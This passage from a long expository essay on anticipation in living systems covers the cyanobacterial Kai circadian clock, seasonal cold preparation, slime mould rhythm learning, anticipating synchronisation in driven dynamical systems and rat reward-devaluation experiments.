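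This relearning is faster when the advantage is larger. With the 6 per cent gain per encounter from the worked example, a mutant's odds against the rest of the population multiply by 1.06 each time. A mutant that starts as one cell in a million therefore needs ln(1,000,000) / 0.059, or about 235 encounters, to make up half the population. With a 50 per cent gain, it needs 34. This is why the reversed environment in Tagkopoulos et al., where the old response was badly wrong at every cycle, could change a population in under a hundred generations, which is less than three days for bacteria that divide every 40 minutes.

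Recent theory has extended the idea from single links to a cell's whole budget of proteins. Omer, Mazzarisi and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary learning of microbial populations in partially predictable environments*, modelled cells that divide their metabolic proteins between the present food and foods that may come next. Proteins for the present food make the cell grow faster now. Proteins for other foods shorten the lag, the slow period after the food changes. In the model, the strain that wins is always the one that would use up the food soonest if it grew alone, counting both the lag and the growth. If λ* is the fastest growth possible on a food, τ the timescale of the lag and D the factor by which the population multiplies before the food runs out, the evolved growth rate is

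λ = λ* / ( 1 + τλ* / ln D )

With λ* at 1 per hour, τ at one hour and a hundredfold expansion, this gives 0.82, so the population grows 18 per cent more slowly than it could in exchange for a quicker start on the next food. When some foods are more likely than others to follow the present one, the evolved protein budgets reflect those probabilities, forming a kind of record that changes only as the population evolves. Omer and colleagues derived this result from a mathematical model and did not test it on living populations.

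Some evidence suggests that past sequences of environments also shape the effects of mutations. Laboratory yeast often ferments glucose into ethanol and then lives on the ethanol, using different genes in each phase. Couce (2024), in *Regulatory networks may evolve to favor adaptive foresight*, discusses experiments by Kinsler and colleagues on yeast evolving under these conditions. In earlier work on the same system, about 85 per cent of the first beneficial mutants improved in both phases, and most of them carried a single mutation in one glucose-sensing pathway. A random mutation would rarely be expected to help in both. Couce suggests that the pathway's long history with this sequence may have shaped it so that its mutations tend to help in both phases, "giving the impression of adaptive foresight". Yeast has had millions of years to refine this way of feeding and may be a special case.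 Couce adds that biologists still need to estimate how often ordinary rewiring would produce such mutations by chance.

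## Cyanobacteria that prepare for dawn and for winter

The gut bacteria and yeast prepare in response to a recent change, such as warming or a supply of lactose. Cyanobacteria, which live by photosynthesis, can also prepare when nothing around them has changed. In constant laboratory light, they still switch genes on and off about once a day. They time these changes with a *circadian clock*, an internal process that repeats roughly every 24 hours without outside cues.

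Biologists long doubted that bacteria had such clocks, because a cell that divides several times a day never lives through a full day and night. Evidence of daily rhythms in cyanobacteria appeared in the 1980s. Jabbur and Johnson (2022), in *Spectres of Clock Evolution*, trace the doubt to thinking about the single cell rather than its lineage, which lives through every night. A cyanobacterium gets all its energy from sunlight, so it must store enough glycogen, a carbohydrate, before dark.

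### Three proteins that keep time

The best-studied species is *Synechococcus elongatus*. Its clock consists of three proteins, KaiA, KaiB and KaiC, named after the Japanese word for "cycle". KaiC molecules form rings of six, and each molecule has two sites, T432 and S431, that can hold a phosphate group. KaiC attaches and removes these phosphates itself, and the other two proteins control which of the two it mostly does. Hu, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *Cyanobacterial Circadian Clock*, describe the cycle in this order:

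1. In the morning, KaiC has no phosphates. KaiA binds to it and speeds up their attachment, first at T432 and then at S431.
2. Towards dusk, KaiC has both phosphates. Its shape changes and exposes a site where KaiB can bind.
3. KaiB, once bound, captures KaiA. With no free KaiA to help it, KaiC loses its phosphates through the night, first from T432 and then from S431.
4. Before dawn, KaiC has lost both. It returns to its original shape and releases KaiA and KaiB, and the free KaiA starts the next round.

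These steps need only ATP, the molecule that supplies energy inside cells. Photosynthesis keeps replenishing ATP in constant light, so the steps can continue without a change in light. In 2005, researchers showed that the three proteins keep cycling in a test tube with ATP, without genes or cells.

A lasting rhythm also requires the KaiC rings to stay in step. If each ring cycled at its own slightly irregular pace, some would soon be gaining phosphates while others lost them, and the overall rhythm would disappear. Chew, Leypunskiy and colleagues (2018), in *High protein copy number is required to suppress stochasticity*, explain how KaiA prevents this. All the rings draw on one pool of KaiA, so the first rings to reach step 3 take it away from the slower ones, which then stop gaining phosphates too. In this respect, the Kai clock is a set of coupled oscillators.

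### How light sets the clock and the clock sets the genes

The normal strain's clock has a period of about 25 hours in constant light, so without correction it would be almost half a cycle late after 12 days. Light corrects it indirectly, by changing the cell's chemistry. In the dark, photosynthesis stops, so the level of ATP falls relative to ADP, the form left after ATP gives up its energy. *Changes in primary metabolism under light and dark conditions* explains that ADP inhibits the attachment of phosphates to KaiC, and that a pulse of darkness therefore shifts the clock. The shift depends on when the darkness comes, because darkness interrupts the attachment during the half of the cycle when KaiC is gaining phosphates, whereas at night KaiC is losing them anyway.

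The clock controls genes through a protein called RpaA, which binds to DNA only when it carries a phosphate. Late in the day, phosphate-laden KaiC activates an enzyme, SasA, that adds this phosphate. At night, another enzyme, CikA, removes it. In *Mechanism and reconstitution of circadian transcription in cyanobacteria*, Fang, Gu and colleagues (2026) found that RpaA can activate or repress genes depending on where it binds. Near the start of the genes for KaiB and KaiC, which are most active at dusk, it helps the cell's gene-copying enzyme attach, and copying increases about fivefold. At *purF*, a gene most active at dawn, RpaA binds where the enzyme would attach and blocks it.

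As the night goes on, RpaA loses its phosphates and leaves the DNA, so the cell can use its dawn genes again while it is still dark. Cells without the gene for RpaA remain in a dawn-like state, according to *Switching of metabolic programs in response to light availability*. In constant light, more than 60 per cent of protein-coding genes follow the clock, and most of them peak at dawn or dusk. Constant light gives the clearest evidence because no outside change can be producing the rhythm. In a real night, the cell has less energy and may carry out less of this programme.

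Fang and colleagues rebuilt the whole chain in a test tube with six proteins, using a gene-copying enzyme from a virus. The rate of copying rose and fell about once a day for more than two days, and adding ADP at the right moment shifted the rhythm. The period was 23.7 hours at 25°C and 20.2 hours at 35°C. Ten degrees of warming therefore made the clock run only 1.17 times as fast, whereas it doubles the speed of many chemical reactions. Without this stability, the clock would keep poor time in a pond that warms and cools.

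### Clocks and hourglasses

A simpler timer works like an hourglass, running once and then relying on each day's light and darkness to restart it. A cell with such a timer can still prepare for dawn, because a process that starts at dusk can trigger a response ten hours later.

*Prochlorococcus marinus*, a very small ocean cyanobacterium, has a timer of this kind. It has genes for KaiB and KaiC but not for KaiA, so it lacks the feedback that keeps the rings in step. Chew and colleagues found that its KaiC gains phosphates in the light and loses them in the dark, but stops cycling when conditions stay constant.

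Losing a working clock looks like a step backwards, but Chew and colleagues argue that it suits a small cell. If N molecules pass independently through m similar steps, the error in their average timing is proportional to

1 / ( m √N )

Quadrupling the number of molecules therefore halves the error. But the rings in a Kai clock share KaiA, so they are not independent, and a chance fluctuation in a few molecules can affect them all. In the researchers' simulation of a cell with few clock proteins, about ten KaiA-capturing complexes were enough to switch the whole cell from gaining phosphates to losing them.

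Chew and colleagues also engineered *S. elongatus* to make its supply of clock proteins adjustable. With about 12,000 copies of KaiC per cell, cells in constant light stayed in step with one another for a week. With about 2,600 copies, neighbouring cells had almost random phases after a few days. *P. marinus* has only about 700 copies, in a cell 10 to 20 times smaller. If it made as many clock proteins as *S. elongatus*, they would be about a fifth of all its protein.

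The researchers then simulated both designs under a day–night cycle, with random changes in light to represent weather, and measured the mutual information between KaiC's state and the time of day. The self-sustaining clock gave more information when there were many proteins, and the hourglass gave more when there were few. Stronger random changes in the light favoured the clock, since an hourglass follows misleading signals more closely. So whether it is better to keep time internally or rely on the environment depends on which is noisier.

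### Competition between fast and slow clocks

A rhythm with a complicated mechanism could still be useless, persisting as a by-product of something else. Ouyang, Andersson and colleagues (1998), in *Resonating circadian clocks enhance fitness in cyanobacteria*, tested whether the clock is useful by growing strains of *S. elongatus* together. The normal strain had a period of about 25 hours, and two mutants, each with a single changed amino acid in KaiC, had periods of about 23 and 30 hours. Grown alone, all three strains doubled at the same rate, about every 6.3 hours in constant light and every 16.1 hours when light and dark alternated.

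The researchers mixed the strains in pairs, in roughly equal numbers, and grew them for 27 days in cycles of 22 or 30 hours, half light and half dark, so total light was the same in both. They also grew some pairs in 24-hour cycles and in constant light.

| Strains in competition | 22-hour day | 24-hour day | 30-hour day | Constant light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (25 h) and fast (23 h) | Fast wins | Normal wins weakly, or both persist | Normal wins | Both persist |
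| Normal (25 h) and slow (30 h) | Normal wins | Normal wins | Slow wins | Both persist |
| Fast (23 h) and slow (30 h) | Fast wins | Not reported | Slow wins | Not reported |

The strain whose period was closest to the length of the day won. The weak result for the fast strain in a 24-hour day fits this pattern, because periods of 23 and 25 hours are equally far from 24. In another type of vessel that kept the cultures growing at constant density, the normal strain rose from 52 to 96 per cent of the population in 15 days when competing with the slow strain in 24-hour days. In 30-hour days it fell to 5 per cent.

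Ouyang and colleagues estimated from the speed of these takeovers that the slow strain's fitness in a 24-hour day was about 0.85 relative to the normal strain. At that fitness, the ratio of slow to normal cells is multiplied by 0.85 in each generation, so a slow strain that starts as half the population falls to about 4 per cent in 20 generations.

The slow strain's win in 30-hour days makes it unlikely that some other defect caused its loss in 24-hour days. As a further check, the researchers replaced its altered *kaiC* gene with the normal one, and the repaired strain coexisted with the normal strain in a 24-hour day.

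All the strains could synchronise with all these light-dark cycles, but the losers settled at an unfavourable phase. A 30-hour clock in a 24-hour day has to gain six hours in every cycle, and even when synchronised its events come late. In the winning combinations of strain and cycle, a photosynthesis gene was least active early in the day and peaked near dusk.

These strains all had a clock, so comparing them tests good timing against bad timing. Comparing anticipation with reaction alone requires a strain without a working clock, which still responds directly to light and darkness. Vanderbilt University's *Testing the fitness of biological clocks* (2004) describes an experiment in which normal cells easily outcompeted such cells in a 24-hour day. Normal cells also outcompeted cells with weakened clocks, but by less.

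In constant light, the clockless cells grew slightly better than normal cells, as Jabbur, Dani and colleagues (2024) report in *Evaluating the Adaptive Fitness of Circadian Clocks and their Evolution*, so they were not just unhealthy. This also counts against the idea that the clock's main benefit is to keep incompatible processes apart, since that benefit should persist in constant light. The idea may still apply to cyanobacteria that fix nitrogen, which must keep nitrogen fixation apart from photosynthesis.

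The clock is a disadvantage in constant light, possibly because it turns photosynthesis down for a night that doesn't come. *Mutations in the circadian cycle drive adaptive plasticity in cyanobacteria* (2025) reports that after 1,200 generations in continuous light, mutations in circadian control had produced a strain with much higher fitness. Mitchell's *E. coli* similarly stopped preparing for maltose after 500 generations without it.

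Anticipation therefore helps these cells when the light changes regularly, but the size of the benefit outside the laboratory is unknown. The period mutants were at a disadvantage only when a competitor was present, and Ouyang and colleagues could not say how the winning strains outgrew the others. The winners may have taken more of the light, nutrients or carbon dioxide, or released something that slowed their rivals.

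### Short days and ice water

Many plants and animals use day length to prepare for a season, an ability called *photoperiodism*. Day length is a good cue because it changes on the same dates every year, and at many latitudes the days start to shorten a month or two before the temperature falls. *Bacteria can anticipate the seasons* (Jabbur, Bratton and Johnson, 2024) tests for this ability in *S. elongatus*. Quanta Magazine's *Even a Single Bacterial Cell Can Sense the Seasons Changing* reports that Carl Johnson, the senior researcher, at first laughed at the idea because he expected cells that get their energy from light to do better after long days.

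The team grew cells on plates at a steady 30°C for eight 24-hour cycles, with 8, 12 or 16 hours of light per cycle. In the middle of the final light period, they put the cells in ice-cold liquid for up to a few hours, then spread them on fresh plates and counted the colonies that grew. Cells from 8-hour days survived two to three times as well as cells from 12- or 16-hour days. None of the cells had been exposed to cold before the test, so the difference could not have been a reaction to earlier cold.

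Deleting the three *kai* genes removed the effect of day length on survival, as did deleting only *kaiA* or the gene for RpaA, SasA or CikA. Yet the cells without *kai* genes still responded to cold itself. Like normal cells, they survived the ice better after a day at 20°C. This is good evidence that preparing for cold and reacting to it depend on different mechanisms.

Short days also bring less light, which could itself have helped the cells survive. Jabbur and colleagues repeated the test at half and at double the usual brightness. Dimmer light improved survival, with or without the *kai* genes. But at every brightness, normal cells survived better after short days than after long ones, so the amount of light cannot fully explain the difference.

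Part of the protection comes from the cell's membrane, which stiffens in the cold. Cells can keep it fluid by using more desaturated lipids, fats whose molecules pack together less tightly. Short days raised the share of these lipids about as much as a day at 20°C did in cells grown with equal days and nights. After eight cycles, 708 genes, about a quarter of the genome, differed in activity between short-day and long-day cells. In cells without the *kai* genes, 384 genes differed.

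A single short day had no effect on survival, and the full benefit took at least four cycles to develop. The cells therefore keep some record of recent days. The record does not last long. After one day in constant light or constant darkness, the differences in survival were no longer statistically significant.

Under ideal conditions *S. elongatus* divides every five to six hours. It grew more slowly in this experiment, where four short-day cycles covered at least 3.2 generations, or at least one division every 30 hours. Even at that rate, the month between the first shortening days and the first cold would span 24 generations, and at the fastest rate it would span about 120 or more. A cell that prepares for winter has therefore never met one, and the cells that benefit are its distant descendants.

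Jabbur and Johnson argue that it makes sense for a cell to prepare for a winter only its descendants will reach, because natural selection acts on the lineage. Monarch butterflies are similar, since a full migration can take up to five generations. Daughter cells inherit the phase of the parent's clock and presumably much of its membrane. Jabbur told Quanta Magazine that the response requires the clock, but that the clock isn't known to measure day length itself. An hourglass timer might instead measure the night, with the clock only supporting it. So far, researchers have shown this seasonal response in only one species of cyanobacteria.

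Many of the genes that short days switch on are also switched on, in the same species, by a day of cold or salt. Jabbur and colleagues suggest that photoperiodism developed when a timer gained control of these older responses to immediate stress. If so, only a new trigger for the winter response had to evolve, because the response itself already existed.

### Is the clock a model of the day?

The Kai clock has a better claim to contain a model than the lactose link in *E. coli*, because it keeps producing later states with no input. Let φ be the fraction of a cycle that the clock has completed since dawn. In constant light, after a time Δ,

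φ(t + Δ) = φ(t) + Δ / P

where P is the period and a value above 1 starts again from 0. This fits the condition for a predictive model that Soto-Astorga and Letelier took from Rosen, under which two routes should end in the same internal state. Suppose that dusk corresponds to a phase of 0.5 and midnight to 0.75. Six hours after dusk, a cell could in principle observe that it was midnight and set its phase to 0.75. Alternatively, it could let a 25-hour clock run from 0.5, which would bring it to 0.74. The results nearly agree.

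The clock runs at the same speed as the day it tracks, so at midnight it is in its midnight state and takes six more hours to reach its dawn state. The review by Jabbur and colleagues describes a clock as providing "an internal estimate of external time", which is an estimate of the present. The cell gets its head start because evolution linked the clock's late-night phase to the dawn genes.

Chew and colleagues write that clocks are useful because they make accurate predictions about the future, which is partly right. If a cell's clock phase is 0.75 and dawn comes at phase 1, its state carries the information that dawn is about six hours away. But the level of the slowly decaying protein in the simulated networks of Tagkopoulos et al. also carries information about how soon food will come, and carrying information about a future event is a weaker property than representing it.

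The Kalman filter is a more favourable comparison for the clock, which also advances on its own before light and darkness shift its phase. The clock can be wrong and light can correct it, so it contains an estimate in a sense that the lactose link does not. But explicit anticipation requires a representation of something future, and the clock estimates only the present hour. Dawn preparation in cyanobacteria is therefore still implicit anticipation, although here the cue is inside the cell.

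The clock is not a runnable model either, because the cell has no separate copy on which to try out an imagined state. To work out what would follow if dusk came three hours early, the cell would have to move its only clock to that phase, and would then lose track of the actual time. Experimenters can set the proteins to a chosen phase with ADP, but there is no evidence that the cell does this to explore possibilities. The clock also runs through only one sequence, so the cell cannot use it to compare a day on which it stores more glycogen with one on which it stores less.

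The winter response resembles a model less than the dawn response does. The cell has no known yearly cycle, and its record of short days covers only the recent past. Nothing in the cell represents cold before the cold arrives. Making the membrane more fluid after short days prepares the cell for the future only as long as short days are followed by cold water.

The relationship between day length and temperature is already changing. Jabbur and Johnson calculated from sea-surface temperatures that warming between 1981 and 2015 was equivalent, at some latitudes, to moving up to 3.5 degrees of latitude towards the equator in autumn and almost 5 degrees in summer. Day length at each latitude stayed the same, so a given day length now comes with warmer water. Cyanobacteria adapted to the old relationship will keep preparing for the old temperatures until mutants with a better-timed response replace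 them. Cyanobacteria may evolve quickly enough to adapt, but species with longer generations that cannot move to other latitudes may not.

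## Slime moulds and coupled oscillators

Cyanobacteria inherit the period of their clock, but the slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* can apparently pick up a new rhythm within a few hours, after an event has happened only three times. In its feeding stage, called a plasmodium, it is a single cell without neurons, although it can contain millions of nuclei and grow to 900 square centimetres. It crawls over damp surfaces at about a centimetre an hour and engulfs bacteria and yeasts.

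### Three pulses of dry air

In *Amoebae Anticipate Periodic Events*, Saigusa, Tero and colleagues (2008) cut the advancing tip from a plasmodium and put it in a narrow lane 28 centimetres long, at 26°C and 90 per cent humidity. They recorded its position every ten minutes. After a few hours they made the air cooler and drier (23°C and 60 per cent) for ten minutes, three times at regular intervals. Almost every plasmodium slowed during each pulse.

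The air then stayed warm and damp, yet many plasmodia slowed again when a fourth pulse was due. In 121 trials with pulses an hour apart, 30 per cent slowed at one of the due times, 20 per cent at two and 10 per cent at three, and 40 per cent did not respond. Pulses 30 to 90 minutes apart gave broadly similar results.

Saigusa and colleagues counted a response only if a plasmodium's speed fell to a single minimum exactly when the pulse was due. Even under this strict rule, some of the dips must be due to chance, because the speed also varies on its own. The average speed across 43 plasmodia is better evidence. It dropped significantly at the first due time, and the team had 39 plasmodia without the regular pulses for comparison.

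The rhythm disappeared after a few hours. The team then gave one more pulse, and between 33 and 63 per cent of the plasmodia slowed again an hour later, depending on when the pulse came. Some slowed even when it came half an hour out of step with the old rhythm. A single pulse carries no information about an interval, so the one-hour timing must have come from inside the plasmodium.

The revival occurred only with one-hour intervals, not with 40 or 80 minutes, so Saigusa and colleagues thought it unclear whether a plasmodium can recall anything. It might simply have a favoured rhythm of about an hour. The revival does resemble recall, and *Thoughts from the forest floor* (Reid, 2023), a review of slime-mould cognition, describes it that way.

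### A population of oscillators

Many chemical and mechanical processes in a plasmodium rise and fall rhythmically, with periods from a second to a day. Saigusa and colleagues built their explanation on these oscillators. Let θ be the fraction of its cycle that an oscillator has completed. It changes as

dθ/dt = ω + α H(t) sin(2πθ) + ξ

where ω is the oscillator's natural frequency, H(t) is 1 during dry air and 0 otherwise, α is the strength of the pulse and ξ is a little random noise. Each oscillator pushes the plasmodium's speed up or down in proportion to cos(2πθ), so its effect is lowest at θ = 0.5. The sine is positive just below 0.5 and negative just above it, which means that a pulse moves every oscillator towards the slow point of its cycle.

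1. Before the pulses, the oscillators are at random points. Their effects cancel, and the speed is steady.
2. An oscillator with a period of one hour returns to its slow point just as the next pulse comes. Three pulses gather such oscillators together. Those with very different periods are at another point each time and do not gather as well.
3. An hour after the last pulse, the gathered oscillators reach their slow point together and the plasmodium slows, although the air has not changed.
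4. Their periods are not exactly equal, so they drift apart. For example, oscillators with periods of 55 and 65 minutes are half a cycle apart after about three hours and cancel each other.
5. Oscillators with the same period are still in step with one another, although this no longer shows in the speed. One more pulse brings the different groups back together, and the slowdowns return until noise scatters them.

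This simple model accounts for both the slowdowns and their revival. It does not explain why the revival needs a one-hour interval, since nothing in the equation is specific to an hour. It also treats the oscillators as independent, whereas neighbouring parts of a real plasmodium synchronise with one another. Reid calls the idea that the slime mould times intervals with its own oscillations "possible (though yet untested)".

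### Doubts about calling it learning

Pershin, La Fontaine and Di Ventra (2008), in *Memristive model of amoeba's learning*, showed that a circuit of four passive components can do much the same. An inductor and a capacitor make the voltage oscillate with a natural period of 8.9 seconds. The other two components are an ordinary resistor and a memristor, whose resistance depends on the voltages previously applied across it. In the simulation, three pulses about nine seconds apart built up the oscillations until they passed a threshold and raised the memristor's resistance. The oscillations then died out slowly, so the voltage kept dipping at the times when further pulses would have come. After a pause, a single pulse set off clear dips again in a circuit that had received regular pulses, while a circuit that had received irregular pulses barely responded.

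Pershin and colleagues ask whether "learning" is the right word for the slime mould, and they use it only for this experiment. They point out that nobody had observed classical conditioning, the kind of learning in Pavlov's dogs, in amoebas. They suggest that the flow inside the cell opens new channels that stay open and act as the memory, whereas in the oscillator model the memory is the timing of the oscillators. A single circuit responds only to its own period, so they would need a collection of circuits to match a plasmodium that responds to intervals from 30 to 90 minutes. *Memory models of adaptive behaviour* (2013) developed such collections and concluded that the available data could neither support nor reject the assumptions behind them.

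Whether the slime mould learns depends largely on the definition. *Relation between learning process and morphology of transport tube network* defines learning as a change in a system's internal state in response to stimuli, followed by an appropriate change in its behaviour towards the same stimuli. The memristor's state also changes, so only the requirement that the behaviour be appropriate could exclude the circuit. It is unclear whether the slime mould meets this requirement, because Saigusa and colleagues did not test whether slowing on time protects a plasmodium from dry air. They note that intervals of 30 to 90 minutes are uncommon in nature and take this to suggest a general capacity for learning rhythms, but it is equally compatible with a side effect of having many oscillators. Reid discusses the result under memory rather than learning, since memory requires only that a system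 store and retrieve information.

The same argument arises over *habituation*, a weakening response to a repeated stimulus. According to Reid, one group found that slime moulds came to tolerate salt after long exposure, apparently because they had absorbed it, while another found that repeated exposure made them avoid it more. Tero and Toshiyuki Nakagaki, who both worked on the 2008 experiment, use cautious wording in a paper with Nishi and colleagues (2026), *Mathematical modeling for a primitive form of habituation in an amoeba*.

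Mueller, Martin and colleagues (2026) report a similar experiment on a different organism in *Anticipation of periodic events influences cell motility in amoeba proteus*. They exposed 21 cells to blue light four times, with 60 to 100 seconds of darkness between exposures. Blue light slows the flow of material inside these cells. When a fifth exposure was due but did not come, the median flow fell by 30 per cent, and 19 cells slowed by more than a fifth. Five cells had slowed that much during one stretch before any blue light, and eight during another, so cells can easily reach this threshold by chance, though 19 is still far more than in either stretch. At the second missing exposure, eight cells slowed that much, and the group as a whole showed no significant slowing then or at the third. The people measuring the flow knew which stretch of film they were looking at. If the result holds up,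 it counts against explanations that depend on the slime mould's veins, because *Amoeba proteus* has none.

According to the oscillator model, the slime mould's anticipation is implicit. Unlike the payoff system in the maze, the mould computes no error when an expected event fails to happen. Its rhythm fades because the oscillators drift apart, and it would fade the same way even if nobody had stopped the pulses on purpose. But unlike in the gut bacteria and the cyanobacteria, a single organism's recent experience sets the timing, with no need for selection over generations.

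### Strong and weak anticipation

Some researchers go further and argue that anticipation in general needs no internal prediction. They take their terms from Dubois's *Mathematical Foundations of Discrete and Functional Systems with Strong and Weak Anticipations* (2003), which calls anticipation *weak* if the system uses a model to predict the future and *strong* if the anticipation comes from the way the system itself works. "Strong" does not mean more accurate or more intelligent.

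Stepp and Turvey (2009), in *On strong anticipation*, illustrate the difference with a baseball player running to catch a high ball. The player could use a model of the ball's flight to work out where it will land. But there is a simpler way. Ignoring air resistance, suppose the ball travels horizontally at speed u and lands after time T. At time t its height is gt(T − t)/2, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, and it is still a horizontal distance u(T − t) from the landing point. Seen from that point, the ratio of height to distance is

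gt / 2u

which grows at a constant rate. A player who sees the ball's image climb steadily is therefore in the right place. If the climb speeds up, the ball will land behind the player, and if it slows down, the ball will land in front. Running so as to keep the climb steady brings the player to the ball without any estimate of where it will come down.

### How a driven system can run ahead

Stepp and Turvey's main example is *anticipating synchronisation*, in which one system affects another, and the second runs ahead of the first. The driver x follows its own dynamics f. The driven system y has the same dynamics, plus a coupling term of strength K that compares the driver's present state with its own state a time τ ago:

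dx/dt = f(x)

dy/dt = f(y) + K [ x(t) − y(t − τ) ]

The variable y can run ahead of x even though neither equation contains a future value. Suppose y(t) = x(t + τ), so that y is now where x will be after a time τ. Then y(t − τ) = x(t), so the bracket is zero and the equation for y reduces to dy/dt = f(y). This holds because x(t + τ) follows the driver's equation at every moment, so both equations are satisfied.

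A solution is useful only if the system returns to it after a disturbance. In *Anticipated synchronization*, Calvo, Chialvo and colleagues work this out for the simplest case, two particles moving along a line. Say the driver moves at 1 metre per second, τ is 2 seconds and K is 0.25 per second. The particles are level when the coupling starts. Two seconds earlier, the driven particle was 2 metres behind the driver's present position, so the coupling adds 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 metres per second to its speed. The driven particle is 1 metre ahead after 2 seconds, 1.75 metres after 4 and 2.04 metres after 6. It overshoots slightly, then settles 2 metres ahead, where the driver will be 2 seconds later.

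Let Δ(t) = y(t) − x(t + τ) be the error in the anticipation. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

dΔ/dt = −K Δ(t − τ)

and the error dies away if K is positive and Kτ < π/2, or about 1.57. In the example Kτ is 0.5. If K were 1, Kτ would be 2. Each correction would then respond too strongly to an error that was already two seconds old, and the driven particle would swing back and forth ever more widely.

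The limit is stricter if small differences in the driver's state grow by themselves, as they do in chaotic systems. When they grow at a rate A, the error equation gains a term:

dΔ/dt = A Δ(t) − K Δ(t − τ)

The solution is then stable only if K > A and

τ < arccos(A/K) / √(K² − A²)

The right-hand side is at most 1/A for any K. If differences grow by 10 per cent per second, the driven system can run at most ten seconds ahead. Simulations of spatial patterns in *Anticipated synchronization in coupled complex Ginzburg-Landau systems* (2014) gave a comparable result. The longest anticipation was close to the time over which the driver's behaviour stays correlated with itself. *Dynamic Long-Term Anticipation of Chaotic States* reports much longer anticipation, but with a larger driven system.

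### Is there a model inside?

Stepp and Turvey argue that the coupling term produces all of the anticipation and is not a model of either system. They are right that the term is not a model, but the driven system also contains f, a copy of the driver's dynamics. The derivation shows that this is a serious problem for their argument. The coupling puts the driven system ahead of the driver and keeps it there, but when the anticipation is perfect, the coupling term is zero and f alone determines what y does next.

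Their treatment of the Kalman filter has the same difficulty. They class the filter as weak anticipation because it contains an explicit model of the process it tracks. In continuous time, it follows an equation of the form dy/dt = f(y) + K(x − y), which is the driven system's equation without the delay. If f is a model in the filter, it is hard to see why it isn't one in the driven system.

Stepp and Turvey's best reply is that the copy need not be exact. In one simulation the driver is the Rössler system, which has three variables and behaves chaotically, and the driven system is a simple oscillator with two. The oscillator still runs ahead of the driver, until the driver suddenly changes course and the oscillator makes a large error. But this example is weaker than it looks, because without its third variable and one small term, the Rössler system is a simple oscillator with the same period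 as the driven one. The third variable stays close to zero most of the time and then jumps. So the driven system has a copy of the driver's regular part, and it fails when the third variable, which the copy leaves out, jumps.

The particles give a cleaner test, because the copy there is just a speed. Calvo and colleagues show that if the driven particle's own speed is v′ and the driver's is v, the driven particle settles at

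y(t) = x(t + τ) + (v′ − v) / K

With v at 1 metre per second and τ at 2 seconds, this gives:

| Driven particle's own speed (m/s) | K (per second) | Final position relative to the driver |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (exact copy) | 0.25 | 2 m ahead |
| 1.2 | 0.25 | 2.8 m ahead |
| 0 (no copy) | 0.25 | 2 m behind |
| 0 (no copy) | 0.7 | 0.57 m ahead |

The last row supports Stepp and Turvey. Delayed feedback alone can make a particle run ahead of its driver, even if the particle would otherwise stand still. Without a copy, however, the lead is only v(τ − 1/K), and because Kτ must stay below 1.57, it cannot exceed about 36 per cent of the lead with an exact copy. The copy also causes errors when the driver's motion changes. If the driver in the first row stopped suddenly, the driven particle would come to rest 4 metres past it.

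The claim that anticipation needs no model is therefore convincing for the baseball player, partly right for the particle without a speed of its own, and wrong for two identical systems unless "model" means something narrower than a copy of the dynamics. It could mean a runnable model, one the system can use to try out imagined states. The driven system's copy of f runs at the same pace as the driver, and the system would lose its lead over the driver if it tried out an imagined state. The cyanobacterial clock has the same limitation.

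In the 2008 model, the slime mould has no delayed feedback and slows in time with the pulses, not ahead of them, so it does not fit the equations exactly. It is closer to a driven system after the driver is gone. Stepp and Turvey found that such a system keeps the driver's rhythm for a while after they cut the coupling, and for longer when its own dynamics are a better match. They suggest interpreting circadian rhythms in constant light the same way. In the slime mould, the match comes from having oscillators with so many different periods that some are bound to be close to the interval between pulses. The pulses synchronise those oscillators, so the plasmodium keeps a copy of the interval but no record of the dry air.

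## Rats that act on what an outcome is now worth

The slime mould's rhythm would stay the same if dry air became harmless, but rats can often take such a change into account. If a rat has learned to press a lever for a certain food, and that food later makes it ill in another cage, the rat presses less when it next has the lever. Psychologists use this result to distinguish an animal that acts on a stored value from one that acts on a prediction of what its action will bring.

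### Learning a maze without food

In the first half of the twentieth century, the leading theories explained animal learning by links between a stimulus and a response, which grew stronger with reward. According to the review *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, supporters compared the animal to a telephone switchboard that connects incoming signals to outgoing ones. The psychologist Edward Tolman thought this account was too limited. He argued that a rat learns the layout of a maze, and he called what it learns a cognitive map.

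Tolman's evidence was *latent learning*, which shows in behaviour only once the animal has a reason to use it. Hugh Blodgett reported it in 1929, and in 1930 Tolman and Charles Honzik tested it in a maze of 14 T-shaped junctions. Each rat ran the maze once a day. Some rats found food at the end every time, while others found nothing for ten days and kept taking wrong turns. These rats first found food on day 11, and on day 12 they did as well as the rats that had found it every day, according to the summary in Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*.

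One meal seems far too little to teach a rat 14 correct turns, so the rats must have learned much of the maze beforehand. What they learned is less clear. Jensen (2006), in *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, reviewed 48 introductory textbooks and objected to the claim that these experiments prove reward is unnecessary for learning and leave the cognitive map as the only explanation. Even the unfed rats got a small reward at the end of a run, because the experimenter took them out of the maze. They might have learned the right turns weakly from that reward and made full use of them only when there was food.

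### Spoiling the reward

A *devaluation test* leaves less room for this kind of doubt. The experimenter changes an outcome's value outside the task, then checks whether the animal's behaviour changes before it tries the action again.

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind whether they pressed or not. The researchers then gave the rats an aversion to one of the foods by following it with an injection of lithium chloride, which causes nausea. This was the food the rats had worked for in the experimental group and the free food in the control group. When the rats were given the lever again, pressing it produced nothing, so earning the food they now disliked could not teach them to press less. The experimental group pressed less than the control group.

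Both groups had been ill, so illness alone does not explain the difference. Later sessions, in which pressing produced food again, confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong. A link that only connects seeing the lever with pressing it contains no information about the food, so it could not have weakened while the rats had no access to the lever.

Butz and Hoffmann describe how Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla refined the test in 1985 by giving each rat two actions with different outcomes. For example, pressing a lever produced food pellets and pulling a chain produced sugar water. The experimenters removed the lever and chain, devalued one outcome, and then let the rats choose between the two actions without any reward. They devalued the outcome with lithium chloride in two versions of the experiment and by letting the rats have their fill of it in the third. In all three,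 the rats preferred the action that had produced the other outcome.

In 1990 Colwill and Rescorla made the outcome depend on the situation as well as the action. During a noise, the lever produced pellets and the chain produced sugar water. During a light, the outcomes were swapped. After the experimenters had paired the sugar water with illness, the rats favoured the lever during the noise and the chain during the light. A single stored value for each action cannot produce this pattern, because both actions had led to both outcomes. Separate values for "lever in noise" and "lever in light" would not be enough either, because neither action was possible when the rats were made ill. The rats must have stored which outcome each action produced in each situation.

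### Tasting the food again

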